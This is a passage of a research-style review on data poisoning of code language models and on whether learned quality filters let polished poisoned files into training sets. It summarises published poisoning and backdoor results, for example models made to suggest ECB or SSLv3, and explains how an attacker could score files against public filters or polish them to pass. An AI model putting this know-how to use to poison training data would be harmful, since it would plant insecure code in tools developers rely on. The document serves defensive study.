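# Learned quality filters for code training data, and whether they reward polished poisoned files

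## What data poisoning is and how code reaches a training set

A code model is a language model that reads and writes program code. Programmers use it for autocomplete in their editor, as a chat assistant, or as an agent that edits a whole project. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text and code, adjusting its parameters until it predicts each token (a word fragment or symbol) well from the tokens before it. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, describes the training aim for code generation as minimizing the average of −log P(token | what came before).

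A loss of that form rewards the model for giving high probability to whatever programmers in the corpus typed. The model learns syntax this way, along with the names and argument orders of popular libraries, the usual shape of a unit test, and programmers' habits. If most files that open an encrypted connection specify an outdated protocol, the model learns to predict that protocol, and the loss does not penalize the choice for being outdated.

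The code comes mostly from public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. The largest open collection is *The Stack v3*, which Hugging Face released in 2026. Its full version covers 224 million GitHub repositories. The subset meant for training holds about 4.9 trillion tokens in 713 languages, too much for people to read before a model trains on it.

Anyone can add to it, though, which makes data poisoning possible. An attacker poisons a model's training data by placing material in it so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is one kind of poisoning, in which the model misbehaves only when a chosen cue, called a trigger, is present in the input. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also studies attacks that need no trigger and so leave a detector less to find. In the threat model of *Backdoors in Code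 Summarizers* (2025), a trigger helps the attacker because the developer evaluates the model on ordinary inputs, sees ordinary results and releases it.

### An early demonstration

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues showed that poisoning could make a code-completion model recommend insecure settings. They posted the paper in July 2020 and published it at USENIX Security in 2021, well before the current generation of coding assistants, and their models were tiny by present standards. One used GPT-2, with somewhat over 100 million parameters, and the other copied Pythia, an older recurrent network that Microsoft had deployed in Visual Studio.

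The team trained both models on 2,800 popular Python repositories, then trained them again with added poisoned files that used three insecure options. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that handles each block of data separately, so identical blocks of plaintext produce identical blocks of ciphertext. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was a low iteration count when turning a password into a key, which makes the password easier to guess. The researchers then inserted lines that called for one of these choices into 1,500 files the models had not seen, and counted how often the models suggested the insecure option first.

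| Model | Insecure suggestion | Ranked first, clean model | Ranked first, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB mode | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | Low iteration count | 0.6% | 77.4% |
| Pythia | ECB mode | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% |

The clean GPT-2 model had the right answer among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the poisoned ones did so between 92.6% and 92.9% of the time, so a developer who watched only overall accuracy would have noticed nothing. The attack had little effect on Pythia's ECB suggestions, however. When the researchers tried to confine the effect to a single victim's repository, it also appeared elsewhere. GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 49.5% of cases in the targeted repositories and in 22.0% of cases in others.

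Reviewers disagree about how to classify this result. Chen and colleagues treat it as a backdoor. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) classes it as an attack on availability because its cue, code that is about to choose an encryption mode, occurs naturally in programmers' files. The result counts as a backdoor if the definition requires only a chosen cue, natural or not.

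It is less clear how far the results of Schuster and colleagues carry over to present models. They planted at least 800 files per attack in a corpus of 2,800 repositories, a share no outsider could reach in The Stack v3. But share may be the wrong measure, since *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Later attacks on code models, such as TrojanPuzzle, are also harder to spot because they keep the most suspicious part of the insecure code out of the planted files.

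### One file's way through the pipeline

A curation pipeline is the ordered series of steps that turns files crawled from public repositories into a model's training set. Suppose a programmer publishes a small repository whose main file, some 1,000 tokens of Python, encrypts a folder of backups. Every function has a clear name and a short description. The program runs and the backups decrypt correctly, but it uses ECB, an insecure encryption mode. The programmer may be an attacker or may have copied an old tutorial, and the file looks the same either way.

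To crawl code for The Stack v3, Hugging Face listed repositories from public records of GitHub activity and from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. It then downloaded the latest state of each repository's default branch. The crawler skipped binary files and files above 5 megabytes, and it took forks (copies of someone else's repository) only if they had at least five stars, GitHub's mark of popularity. None of these rules depends on what the code does, so the backup file gets through.

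**License selection.** Next, a tool searches for license texts and assigns what it finds to the neighboring files. Hugging Face excludes files whose license is not permissive and keeps those with no detectable license. In the previous version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), 96.93% of repositories had no repository-level license information, so the team had to look for it file by file. Hugging Face warns that its license labels are only as accurate as the tool and GitHub's metadata. Even a correct label only covers permission to reuse the code and does not measure its quality.

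**Near-deduplication** removes files that are almost copies of one another. The software splits each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares two files' sets of runs, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Calculating this exactly for billions of files would take too much computation, so the software estimates it from short signatures. It groups files with a similarity of 0.7 or more and keeps one from each group.

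Suppose somebody copies the backup program and repairs it by changing two separate lines of ten tokens each. Of the 996 runs in each file, 28 differ, so the similarity is 968/1,024, or about 0.95, and the two versions land in the same group. For the training set, Hugging Face keeps the file from the repository with the most stars, breaking ties by forks, then license, then earlier creation date. The safe version is therefore kept if its repository has more stars. Schuster and colleagues had already warned that star counts can be manipulated.

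Chopra's *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) measured a related weakness in corpora that include every past version of a file. BigCode, the collaboration behind the first two versions of The Stack, released a deduplication script that kept the current version of only 40–52% of files, because it ignores dates when choosing which file in a group to keep. Sorting the versions newest first raised the figure to 94%. The Stack takes a single snapshot of each repository, so it doesn't have to choose between past versions, but snapshots become outdated. Chopra cites Jahanshahi and Mockus's finding that 17% of files in The Stack v2 have newer versions, some of which fix bugs.

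**Rule-based filters.** A rule-based filter applies fixed rules. The ones for The Stack v3 follow those of Lozhkov and colleagues closely, with a few adjustments:

- fewer than 25% alphabetic characters
- an average line longer than 100 characters, or any line longer than 1,000
- more than 100,000 lines
- a notice in the first five lines that a program generated the file
- large blocks of encoded data

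The rules remove any file that meets one of these conditions, with exceptions for some formats. They are good at catching data dumps and machine output. Together with caps on bulky formats, they helped cut HTML in The Stack v2 from about 2,420 gigabytes after deduplication to 99 in the training set. They remove little ordinary code. Python went from 56.93 million files to 56.19 million, a loss of 1.3%. The backup file has short lines, plenty of letters and nothing encoded, so it stays.

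Lozhkov and colleagues also ran a malware scanner, which compares files with signatures of known malicious programs. It removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. No signature would match a weak encryption mode, because it is not malware. Hugging Face says that The Stack v3 may contain malicious code.

The published stages of The Stack v3 end there, but many developers then add a **learned quality filter**, a trained model that scores each file's quality and is used to keep or drop files by that score. The model typically learns to imitate ratings that a much larger annotator model gave to a sample of files. This is the first stage that selects heavily by content. Hugging Face made the *Stack-Edu* dataset by running such a filter over the StarCoder2 training data. According to the token counts in *SmolLM2* (2025), the filter cut Python from 50.6 billion tokens to 21.8 billion, a keep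 rate (the share a filter lets through) of 43%. The keep rate was 23% for C++ and 92% for Java.

*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) describes the aim of such filters as selecting "semantically rich and well-documented samples". The backup file is well documented. The filter scores its text without running it, and whether a wrong result or a weak cipher lowers the score depends on what the filter learned.

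**Training.** The model trains on the surviving file along with the rest and becomes very slightly more likely to write ECB after similar code. One file will not matter much, but many files that use ECB in the same way can, as the table above shows.

The order of the steps varies between pipelines. The one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) applies rules first, then a small scoring model, then deduplication. Its quality filter therefore scores near-copies that pipelines with earlier deduplication would already have removed.

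### What the attacker can do

The relevant attacker is fairly weak and can publish files in public repositories but cannot see or alter the pipeline that collects them. Yang and colleagues likewise define data poisoning as an attack by an adversary who has no access to the model, its parameters or its training process, and can only put material where a developer may gather it. They say a realistic attack should poison less than 5% of the training data, and they criticize earlier experiments that poisoned as much as 20%. A stronger attacker, such as a supplier who trains the model for a customer, could tamper with the parameters directly and would not need to get past a filter.

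This attacker may have the advantage of being able to run publicly released filters and learn a file's score before publishing it. Outsiders already run such filters for honest reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes scoring code with the classifiers that Hugging Face had built for its SmolLM models. Keeping filters private prevents both attackers and independent auditors from checking scores this way. Rules like the limits on line length are public in any case.

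### Tidy, correct and safe

People use "quality" for at least three properties of a file. A file is *tidy* if it is well presented, with consistent layout, sensible names and helpful comments. It is *correct* if it does what it is supposed to do. It is *safe* if using it, or learning from it, does not expose anyone to harm. These properties often occur together in good software, which is presumably why a filter that measures one can seem to measure all three.

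Zhang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that incorrect code can pass rule-based curation. They collected code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately wrong material to AI companies' crawlers, and annotated a sample by hand. They found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the StarCoder2 curation pipeline, against 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. That pipeline relies on rules and deduplication and has no learned quality filter for code, so the result doesn't show whether a trained scorer would do better.

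The backup program is the opposite case, tidy and correct but unsafe. It passes any test of whether backups can be restored intact, so running the code, the obvious remedy for Zhang and colleagues' defective samples, would not expose the flaw. Code that nobody has poisoned can also be unsafe. One of the reviewers of Schuster and colleagues' paper pointed out that two of the three real repositories in its case studies misused cryptography before they were poisoned. A scientist's private script with one-letter names and no comments might be correct and harmless, yet a filter that favors documentation would be likely to discard it.

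Tidiness is also now the easiest of the three to produce. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a 2025 crawl of GitHub already includes substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped write. Do learned quality filters favor the tidy code that language models write, and does that help an attacker who plants clean-looking files to corrupt a model?

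## How learned filters score code

Because a learned quality filter typically imitates the ratings of a larger annotator model, what it rewards depends on the instructions for that rating and on how much of the rating a small model can reproduce. Developers usually build such a filter in four steps:

1. They draw a sample of files, often a few hundred thousand, and have the annotator model rate each file against a written rubric, which describes good and bad files and fixes a scale.
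2. They train a much smaller model on this sample, with the text of a file as input and its rating as the target.
3. They run the small model over the whole corpus, so that every file has a score.
4. They apply a rule that turns scores into training data. The usual rule is a threshold, but some developers drop a fixed share of files from the bottom and others draw high-scoring files more often.

Training typically adjusts the small model f to minimize the average of (f(xᵢ) − rᵢ)², where rᵢ is the annotator's rating of file xᵢ. A threshold rule then keeps a file x if f(x) ≥ t.

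The filters use two models because running the annotator on a whole corpus would be too expensive. When Hugging Face filtered 15 trillion tokens of web text for its FineWeb-Edu dataset, even the small classifier took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The annotator had 70 billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as the classifier.

A file's score can differ from what the rubric calls for because the annotator may misjudge files and the small model only approximates the annotator. A type of flaw reliably lowers scores only if the annotator noticed it in the sample and marked files down for it, and the small model had enough of those examples to learn to recognize it.

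### phi-1 and the student reader

For code, the recipe goes back to phi-1, a small Python model from Microsoft. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that random samples from public repositories included files that made no sense without other files, long stretches of constants and settings, and algorithms buried in badly documented functions. They argued that a person would learn little from such material and suspected that the same was true of language models.

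"Textbooks Are All You Need" filtered the Python part of The Stack and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which together held over 35 million samples and 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 labeled about 100,000 samples (0.3%) for their educational value "for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". An existing code model turned each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to predict GPT-4's labels from these embeddings. The filter kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly a sixth.

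The team measured the effect on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions and tests check the results. A model with 350 million parameters leveled off at 12.19% on the unfiltered data, even after 96,000 training steps (about 200 billion tokens). The same kind of model reached 17.68% on the filtered data after 36,000 steps. Adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised the score to 20.12%.

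That is a large gain for so small a model, and it helps explain why others copied the method. But HumanEval problems call for short, self-contained functions with clear descriptions, which is close to the kind of code GPT-4 was instructed to prefer. The result shows that the filter selects good training data for this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about code in large projects, and it is no evidence about security because the tests only check return values.

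Gunasekar and colleagues give an example from each end of the scale. The low-value file is the constructor of a text-editor plug-in, which only sets more than a dozen fields to empty or default values. The high-value file has three short functions that normalize vectors and compute distances between them, each with a one-line description. Most programmers would probably agree with that choice, but the function described as computing the cosine distance returns 2 − 2cos θ, twice the usual 1 − cos θ. The extra factor makes no difference when ranking vectors by nearness, but it misleads anyone who needs the distance itself. The rubric is about how well a file teaches, and a clear name, a short description and a compact body all count in a file's favor whether or not the formula matches the description.

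### FineWeb-Edu and Stack-Edu

In 2024 Hugging Face applied the idea to web pages, then to code again. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The developers tried several rubric formats and got the best results from an additive one, in which Llama builds up the score one criterion at a time. To keep it from favoring highly technical pages such as research abstracts, they told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a linear model on top of a fixed text-embedding model, rounded its output to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

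This classifier had an F1 score of 0.82 on 50,000 pages held back for testing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept pages that Llama rated 3 or higher) and recall (the share of pages Llama rated 3 or higher that the classifier kept). It therefore measures how well the classifier copies Llama's ratings, not whether those ratings are right. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, and shifted the mix of subjects toward education and history and away from business and entertainment.

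Stack-Edu applies the same method to code. According to *SmolLM2*, Hugging Face took the 15 largest languages in the StarCoder2 training data, about 450 billion tokens, and trained a separate classifier for each on 500,000 files that Llama 3 70B had rated from 0 to 5. The classifiers are built on StarEncoder, a small model that represents code as numbers. Filtering with a threshold of 3 for most languages left about 125 billion tokens, 28% of the original.

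The overall figure doesn't show the large differences between languages. The table gives keep rates for the four largest languages, and their scores on HumanEval (Python) and MultiPL-E, which translates problems like HumanEval's into other languages.

| Language | Before filtering (billion tokens) | After filtering (billion tokens) | Keep rate | Benchmark score, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
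| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% | 20.7 → 25.6 |
| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23% | 16.7 → 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 25% | 18.2 → 22.4 |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% | 17.6 → 22.7 |

Java did better with a threshold of 2, which presumably explains its high keep rate. The choice also raised Java's share of the data from about a tenth of the input to a third of Stack-Edu. For Markdown, which MultiPL-E does not cover, the developers chose the threshold by looking at the files.

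Java gained 5.1 points with only 8% of its tokens removed, slightly more than Python gained with 57% removed. Perhaps the worst Java files do a lot of damage. But Hugging Face continued training a half-finished SmolLM2 on 200 billion tokens of code, spread evenly over all 15 languages, so better Python and C++ may have improved the model's Java too. If so, the scores support the filter as a whole but provide little evidence about the right threshold for any one language.

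Hugging Face has published the classifiers with notes on their limitations. On the page for *stack-edu-classifier-cpp*, which scores C++, the developers explain that the classifier reads 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for long files. The 1,000-token backup program from the previous section would just fit, but the classifier would score a longer file only on its opening. It also judges each file without the rest of the project, and the developers warn that it "might overfit to thoroughly commented code".

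The C++ classifier matches Llama's whole-number rating exactly in 55% of cases. If its reported loss of 0.43 is a mean squared error, the usual choice for this kind of model, its typical error is about two thirds of a point. At the threshold of 3 its F1 is 0.66, which could mean, for instance, that Llama rated a third of the files it keeps below 3, and that it misses a third of the files Llama rated 3 or higher. Hugging Face reports F1 between 0.5 and 0.8 at this threshold across languages, highest for Python, SQL, C and Rust and lowest for HTML, TypeScript and C#. At a threshold of 2, F1 is between 0.8 and 0.9 for most languages, so the classifiers are better at spotting bad files than at telling good files from mediocre ones.

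One reason may be that the developers froze StarEncoder and trained only the small final part that turns its output into a score. The score can therefore draw only on features StarEncoder already had. BigCode trained StarEncoder mainly to fill in hidden tokens, which teaches a model what code usually appears in a given place. This helps it recognize ordinary, well-presented code, but a subtle mistake often looks very much like the usual code.

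### Seed-Coder's four criteria

ByteDance set out to replace hand-written rules almost entirely. *Seed-Coder* (2025), its report on a family of code models with 8 billion parameters, argues that rules can only express what experts can define precisely and agree on. Its example is a class template with very long comments, which some programmers think help a model understand the code and others think crowd the code out. With a scoring model, the developers don't have to settle this question in a rule, but the answer still depends on the rubric's request for "a reasonable amount of comments" and the annotator's interpretation of that phrase.

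ByteDance first removed duplicates and files that did not parse, which cut the raw volume by about 98%. The developers then sampled 222,066 files in common languages and had DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a general chat model from 2024, rate each from 0 to 10 with four criteria in view:

- **Readability** covers comments, consistent names and conventional formatting.
- **Modularity** asks for short functions, each with a distinct purpose.
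- **Clarity** penalizes redundancy, leftover debugging output and blocks of commented-out code.
- **Reusability** asks for complete functionality that is easy to build into other projects, without syntax errors, logical errors or too much hard-coded data.

Correctness appears only once in this list, as an item under reusability, and security does not appear. The other three criteria concern presentation and structure. A strict annotator could still give a low score to a neat program with a serious bug, since it gave only one overall score and the list does not fix the weights. DeepSeek-V2-Chat wrote an explanation for each score, but ByteDance kept only the number, so the small model had to infer from the scores alone which features of a file raised them. Good formatting is visible on every line, while a logical error may be in a single comparison, so the small model probably learns formatting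 more easily.

Seed-Coder's developers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They preferred this to a pass-or-fail classifier because it let them adjust how strict the filter was. To preserve variety, they removed only about the lowest-scoring 10% of files, which left about a trillion tokens in 89 languages. Compared with Stack-Edu's filter, Seed-Coder's is more a way to remove very bad files than to select very good ones.

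The report includes an example of neatly presented but incorrect code. A Python function takes a temperature and is supposed to print a matching phrase. Its documentation lists six ranges, the input and the return value, and its conditions are neatly laid out. But the condition for "Freezing" requires a number below 0 and above 1 at the same time, so that branch never runs. Temperatures from 11 to 20 produce "Very Cold" instead of the documented "Cold", and those from 31 to 40 produce both "Normal" and "Hot". The function also returns nothing, although its documentation lists a string as the return value.

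ByteDance presents the function as code that can fool human reviewers, since a reviewer who skims it will see good structure and move on. The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that a scoring model would do better. A small model trained on overall scores may also respond mainly to surface structure. The filter would drop the function only if it scored in the bottom tenth.

### Filters in current pipelines

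The Olmo 3 team scored its code with Hugging Face's classifiers but replaced the threshold with sampling. For pretraining, it used Stack-Edu as it was and changed only the balance of languages, giving more weight to Python and less to Java and Markdown. It also repeated the data, so that a pool of 137 billion tokens supplied 409 billion tokens of training. The team used the scores again in a later, much shorter stage of training on 100 billion more carefully selected tokens. For that stage, it sorted the code in each language into buckets by educational score and took a weighted random sample of files from the top 20% of buckets.

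In small training experiments, this worked better than drawing code in its natural proportions or taking only the top-scoring files. The comparison with top-scoring files suggests that the highest-scoring files are not reliably the most useful, or that they are too similar to one another to train on alone. For web text, the team used a different classifier and repeated documents from the best-scoring groups up to seven times, so a score can determine how often a document appears in training as well as whether it appears.

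Other developers have applied the same classifiers more strictly. For *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) trained a 430-million-parameter model on 72 billion tokens and scored Python files with a Stack-Edu classifier. He raised the cut-off from 3.75 to 4.1 and then to 4.25. Between the first two cut-offs, his pool of educational Python shrank from 12.0 billion tokens to 1.4 billion. Hugging Face notes on the C++ classifier's page that it does not distinguish well between higher-rated samples. If the Python classifier has the same weakness, cut-offs above 4 select files in the range where its scores are least informative.

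*JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a more elaborate rating step, in which the Chinese retailer JD.com had a 32-billion-parameter model score each sample file ten times and kept the lowest score. JD.com then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict that minimum for files of up to 32,000 tokens, a far larger window than Stack-Edu's. Scores between 2.5 and 6 count as medium quality, and scores above 6 count as high.

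Taking the minimum of the ten ratings makes the annotation stricter. If the annotator notices a certain bug in only one reading out of five, a single rating would miss it 80% of the time, while at least one of ten independent readings would catch it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Readings by the same model are surely not independent, so the real benefit is smaller, and the minimum also preserves any unfairly low mark. Still, this is one of the few published steps that could make a learned filter more sensitive to errors without changing the rubric. The stricter marks affect the rest of the corpus only if the 3-billion-parameter scorer learns them.

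JD.com also let the scorer take over work from the rules. Where the scores suggested that a rule was removing too much, the developers moved the signal behind the rule into the scoring stage. (They put code that a model had rewritten through the same scorer, where it typically scored above 8.)

Rubrics have become more detailed since phi-1. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a paper on having models rewrite code at scale, uses a rubric that first gives a zero to files such as configuration files, automatically generated code, and files that contain only data or only documentation. Files with "severe security issues" also get a zero, such as those with dangerous injections (where outside input can run as a command) or exposed secrets in production code. Other files get a score from 1 to 10 on weighted criteria, with expectations adjusted to the type of code. The overall aim, "high-quality, educational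 code", is much the same as phi-1's in 2023.

The security condition is an improvement because it gives annotators a reason to look for harm as well as untidiness. However, its examples are problems that a reader can recognize by reading the code, and the backup program contains no injection and exposes no secret. The annotator would have to decide whether ECB counts as a severe issue, and the small model would then need enough such cases in its sample to learn the pattern.

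Hugging Face calls the training version of The Stack v3 "quality-filtered" on the page for the full corpus, but the phrase refers only to rules inherited from StarCoder2, not to a learned filter. By Hugging Face's figures, the corpus shrinks from 99.3 terabytes after deduplication to 15.9 in the training set, presumably because the rules cap or discard bulky data and markup. For example, they drop HTML files in which visible text makes up less than 20% of the content.

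Hugging Face also publishes the corpus from before near-duplicate selection and quality filtering. Each file comes with information such as its license, its group of near-copies, and whether a tool judged it to be generated or third-party code. The company invites users to apply any quality filter they like. Code from The Stack v3 used to train a model may therefore have passed a private learned filter or none at all, and an auditor cannot tell which from the dataset's name.

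### Filters that learn from examples

The other main design defines quality through examples instead of a written rubric. Developers choose a set of documents they consider good, draw another set from the ordinary crawl, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. A document's score is the estimated probability that it came from the good set.

The method is older than phi-1. OpenAI used such a classifier for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta later used one for LLaMA with Wikipedia as the good set. *SmolLM2* reports that DCLM, a large web dataset from 2024, instead took its positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. GPT-4 wrote the OpenHermes material, so the classifier learned to treat text written by a language model in the style of a helpful assistant as good.

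The classifier is fastText, which averages learned vectors for the words and short word sequences in a document and makes a linear decision from the result. This makes it very fast, but it also means it responds to vocabulary and phrasing and cannot follow an argument. DCLM kept 3.8 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's developers trained a similar classifier for its web text and added two large collections of conversations with ChatGPT to the positive examples.

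In *SmolLM2*, Hugging Face compared the two designs by training one model on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and another on the same amount from DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions (37.5 against 35.5), and on the science questions of ARC (57.5 against 53.5). The DCLM model did better on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene (62.3 against 60.1), and on CommonsenseQA (40.1 against 36.2). Each filter helped most on tests that resemble what its developers had asked for, much as phi-1's filter did on HumanEval.

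These filters mostly score web text, but developers of code models use them too. ByteDance trained a fastText model to find web pages related to code. It found 99% of such pages, but only 45% of the pages it selected were relevant. A large model then scored the pages for quality. *Seed-Coder* reports that this model favored uniformly formatted sites over forums, which the developers tried to correct.

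### What such filters select for

In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether the example-based design selects documents that resemble the good set, as most people assume. They scored RedPajama-V2, a web crawl of 32 trillion tokens, with classifiers trained on six different good sets, including OpenHermes and another collection written by OpenAI's models. For each classifier, they trained models with 350 million parameters on only the top-scoring fraction of the crawl.

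Stricter filtering generally improved results on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. For most of the good sets, it improved the models' predictions of text from the good set only up to a point. Under the strictest filters, some models predicted that text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. This suggests that the filter did not work by selecting text similar to the good set, since that should have made the models better at predicting it.

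The explanation lies in what a classifier of this kind computes. Write p_good(x) for the probability of document x under the good set and p_crawl(x) for its probability under the crawl. An ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x)),

which rises with the ratio p_good(x) / p_crawl(x). A document can therefore score well by being typical of the good set or by being unusual in the crawl. Take a document with p_good = 0.010 and p_crawl = 0.005. Its ratio is 2 and its score 0.67. Another document, with p_good = 0.001 and p_crawl = 0.00005, is ten times less typical of the good set, but its ratio is 20 and its score 0.95.

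Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by splitting one of the good sets into ten parts according to the classifier's scores. As they filtered the crawl more strictly, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and sharply worse at predicting the bottom one. The classifier was in effect favoring the part of the good set least like the crawl. That part was also closest to the benchmark questions, which explains the better test results.

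They also ran a stricter test of whether the score measures quality. If one dataset is a cleaner version of another, a model trained on the clean version should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text, because clean data is easier to learn from. The researchers confirmed this with text they had damaged by shuffling tokens at random. They did not find it among subsets chosen by classifier score, and concluded that the score is closer to "stylistic or domain similarity". The test shows that the score does not track cleanliness in general. It does not show how the score responds to small errors, because shuffling tokens is a crude kind of damage, while a planted bug leaves a file fluent.

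In 2026 the team presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The new abstract no longer claims that the results challenge the view of the score as a meaningful notion of quality. It adds the finding that training on filtered web data can beat training on the good set itself, even when the good set is large enough. In the summary for general readers, the team remains cautious, writing that current filters may not measure quality as directly as people commonly assume.

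The Apple team worked with web text and did not discuss what the ratio implies for code. If developers train an example-based code filter and assistant-style programs are common among its positive examples, those programs will score highly as long as they are rare in the crawl used for comparison. As more of GitHub comes from coding assistants, p_crawl rises for such files and their advantage shrinks, but only if the developers retrain the classifier on a recent crawl. A classifier trained against code from 2022 would keep scoring assistant-style files as if they were still rare.

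The formula does not apply to Stack-Edu or Seed-Coder, whose small models predict a score without comparing files to a good set. In those filters, any advantage for polished code must come from the rubric, the annotator's preferences, or what the small model learns easily.

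## Three views of what quality filters do to poisoned code

Researchers disagree about whether learned quality filters help an attacker, and so do people who discuss poisoning tools online. Zhang and colleagues read 43 Reddit threads that made testable claims about the output of such tools. Posters in 11 threads claimed that the output gets past the filters on pretraining data, and posters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

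The research supports a polish view (filters favor an attacker who presents files well), a barrier view (filters keep out much of the poison) and an indifference view (filters do neither). None of the studies behind these views ran a learned code filter over poisoned code, so each argument extrapolates from a related case, such as web pages or rule-based code filters.

### Filters reward polish

The argument rests on how developers build the filters:

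1. Developers keep files by a score that imitates a larger language model's ratings.
2. Better presentation raises the score even when the content stays the same.
3. Anyone with a language model can improve a file's presentation at almost no cost.
4. An attacker who wants a file to get through has a reason to do this. Many honest authors, such as a scientist writing a private script, do not.

A learned filter therefore admits a larger share of the attacker's files than of honest but untidy ones.

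The argument depends mostly on the claim about presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that rewording web pages in Wikipedia's style raised their scores, and they warn that "malicious actors could leverage these limitations to bypass filtering". They say the weakness matters more in pretraining than in later stages because developers filter instruction data heavily and sometimes check it by hand, whereas a pretraining corpus is so large that it is "to some degree, unverifiable". If the filter is the only step that judges content, no later step will catch its mistakes. Part of the problem comes from the annotator model, which gave higher scores than human raters did, so a small model that copied the annotator more closely would not fix it.

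For code, the closest evidence comes from language models that judge whether a program is correct. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) edited correct and incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems in five languages without changing what the programs do, for example by adding a comment or an unused function. None of the six judge models gave stable verdicts. Comments vouching for the code usually made the judges more lenient toward wrong programs, and asking a judge to write test cases first did not remove the problem.

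One of these results does not fit the polish view well. Replacing meaningful variable names with long random strings also tended to make the judges more lenient, though most programmers would say it makes code worse. The judges responded to the surface of the code but did not consistently reward tidiness. Unlike a quality filter, they also had a task description to compare the program with.

The claim about honest authors may weaken with time. As more of them publish code that an assistant wrote or cleaned up, polished honest files become more common, and a polished poisoned file has less of an advantage.

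### Filters are a useful barrier

This argument begins with the poison:

1. A backdoor usually needs a cue that is rare in ordinary data, or the developer's tests would expose it.
2. Rare cues, and texts that an attacker has optimized by computer, tend to look odd or garbled, and a quality scorer gives such text low marks.
3. Hand-written rules miss errors in fluent code, but a capable model that takes in the whole file can detect some of them.
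4. Developers can afford to run a small scorer over every file.

Scoring therefore removes much of the poison that rules let through, and it makes the remainder harder to produce.

Some of the evidence about odd text comes from Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), who wanted their poison to get through. In *Winter Soldier*, they looked for a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. Their planted texts teach the model a secret response that appears nowhere in the training data. A computer chose the words for their effect on the model, so the texts read as strings of unrelated fragments, and a quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. The researchers did not try to disguise the texts and expect that later work could make them stealthier, so their result supports the barrier view only for undisguised poison.

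Similarly, the figure of 250 documents comes from a study that put documents containing gibberish straight into the training data, without a curation step. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, because this effect is easy to measure during pretraining. A defender of the barrier view can argue that a quality filter would have had a good chance of removing these documents, but this argument does not cover the study's other backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German and does not require gibberish. The study found the same dependence on the number of documents for that backdoor.

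In *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance argues for scoring code with a language model instead of relying on rules written by experts. Such rules can conflict, and they take a lot of work to maintain across many languages. An earlier project, OpenCoder, used more than 130 of them. Judging a file properly also requires understanding its whole context, which people cannot do at scale. ByteDance's example is a Python script for an LED display, whose rows of numbers make sense only when seen as a picture. A language model, ByteDance argues, can apply "nuanced standards of code quality" consistently to billions of files.

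The LED script is better evidence of the limits of human reading than of the scorer's strength. ByteDance's rubric gives a zero to files that consist mostly of hard-coded numbers, so the scorer might well discard a file made up of such rows. The argument from trends is stronger. ByteDance cites Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argues that methods built on human expertise help at first and then level off, while methods that use more computation keep improving. If that holds for filters, scorers will get better at detecting errors as language models improve, and lists of rules will not. However, ByteDance wanted better training data, so applying this argument to defense against poisoning is an inference.

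### Filters neither help nor hinder

The indifference view needs fewer premises:

1. Developers train quality filters to separate well-made documents from poor ones, and hostile intent plays no part in the training.
2. Such a filter responds to the form of a document, meaning its layout, its vocabulary and the kind of document it is.
3. An attacker can give a poisoned document the same form as a sound one.

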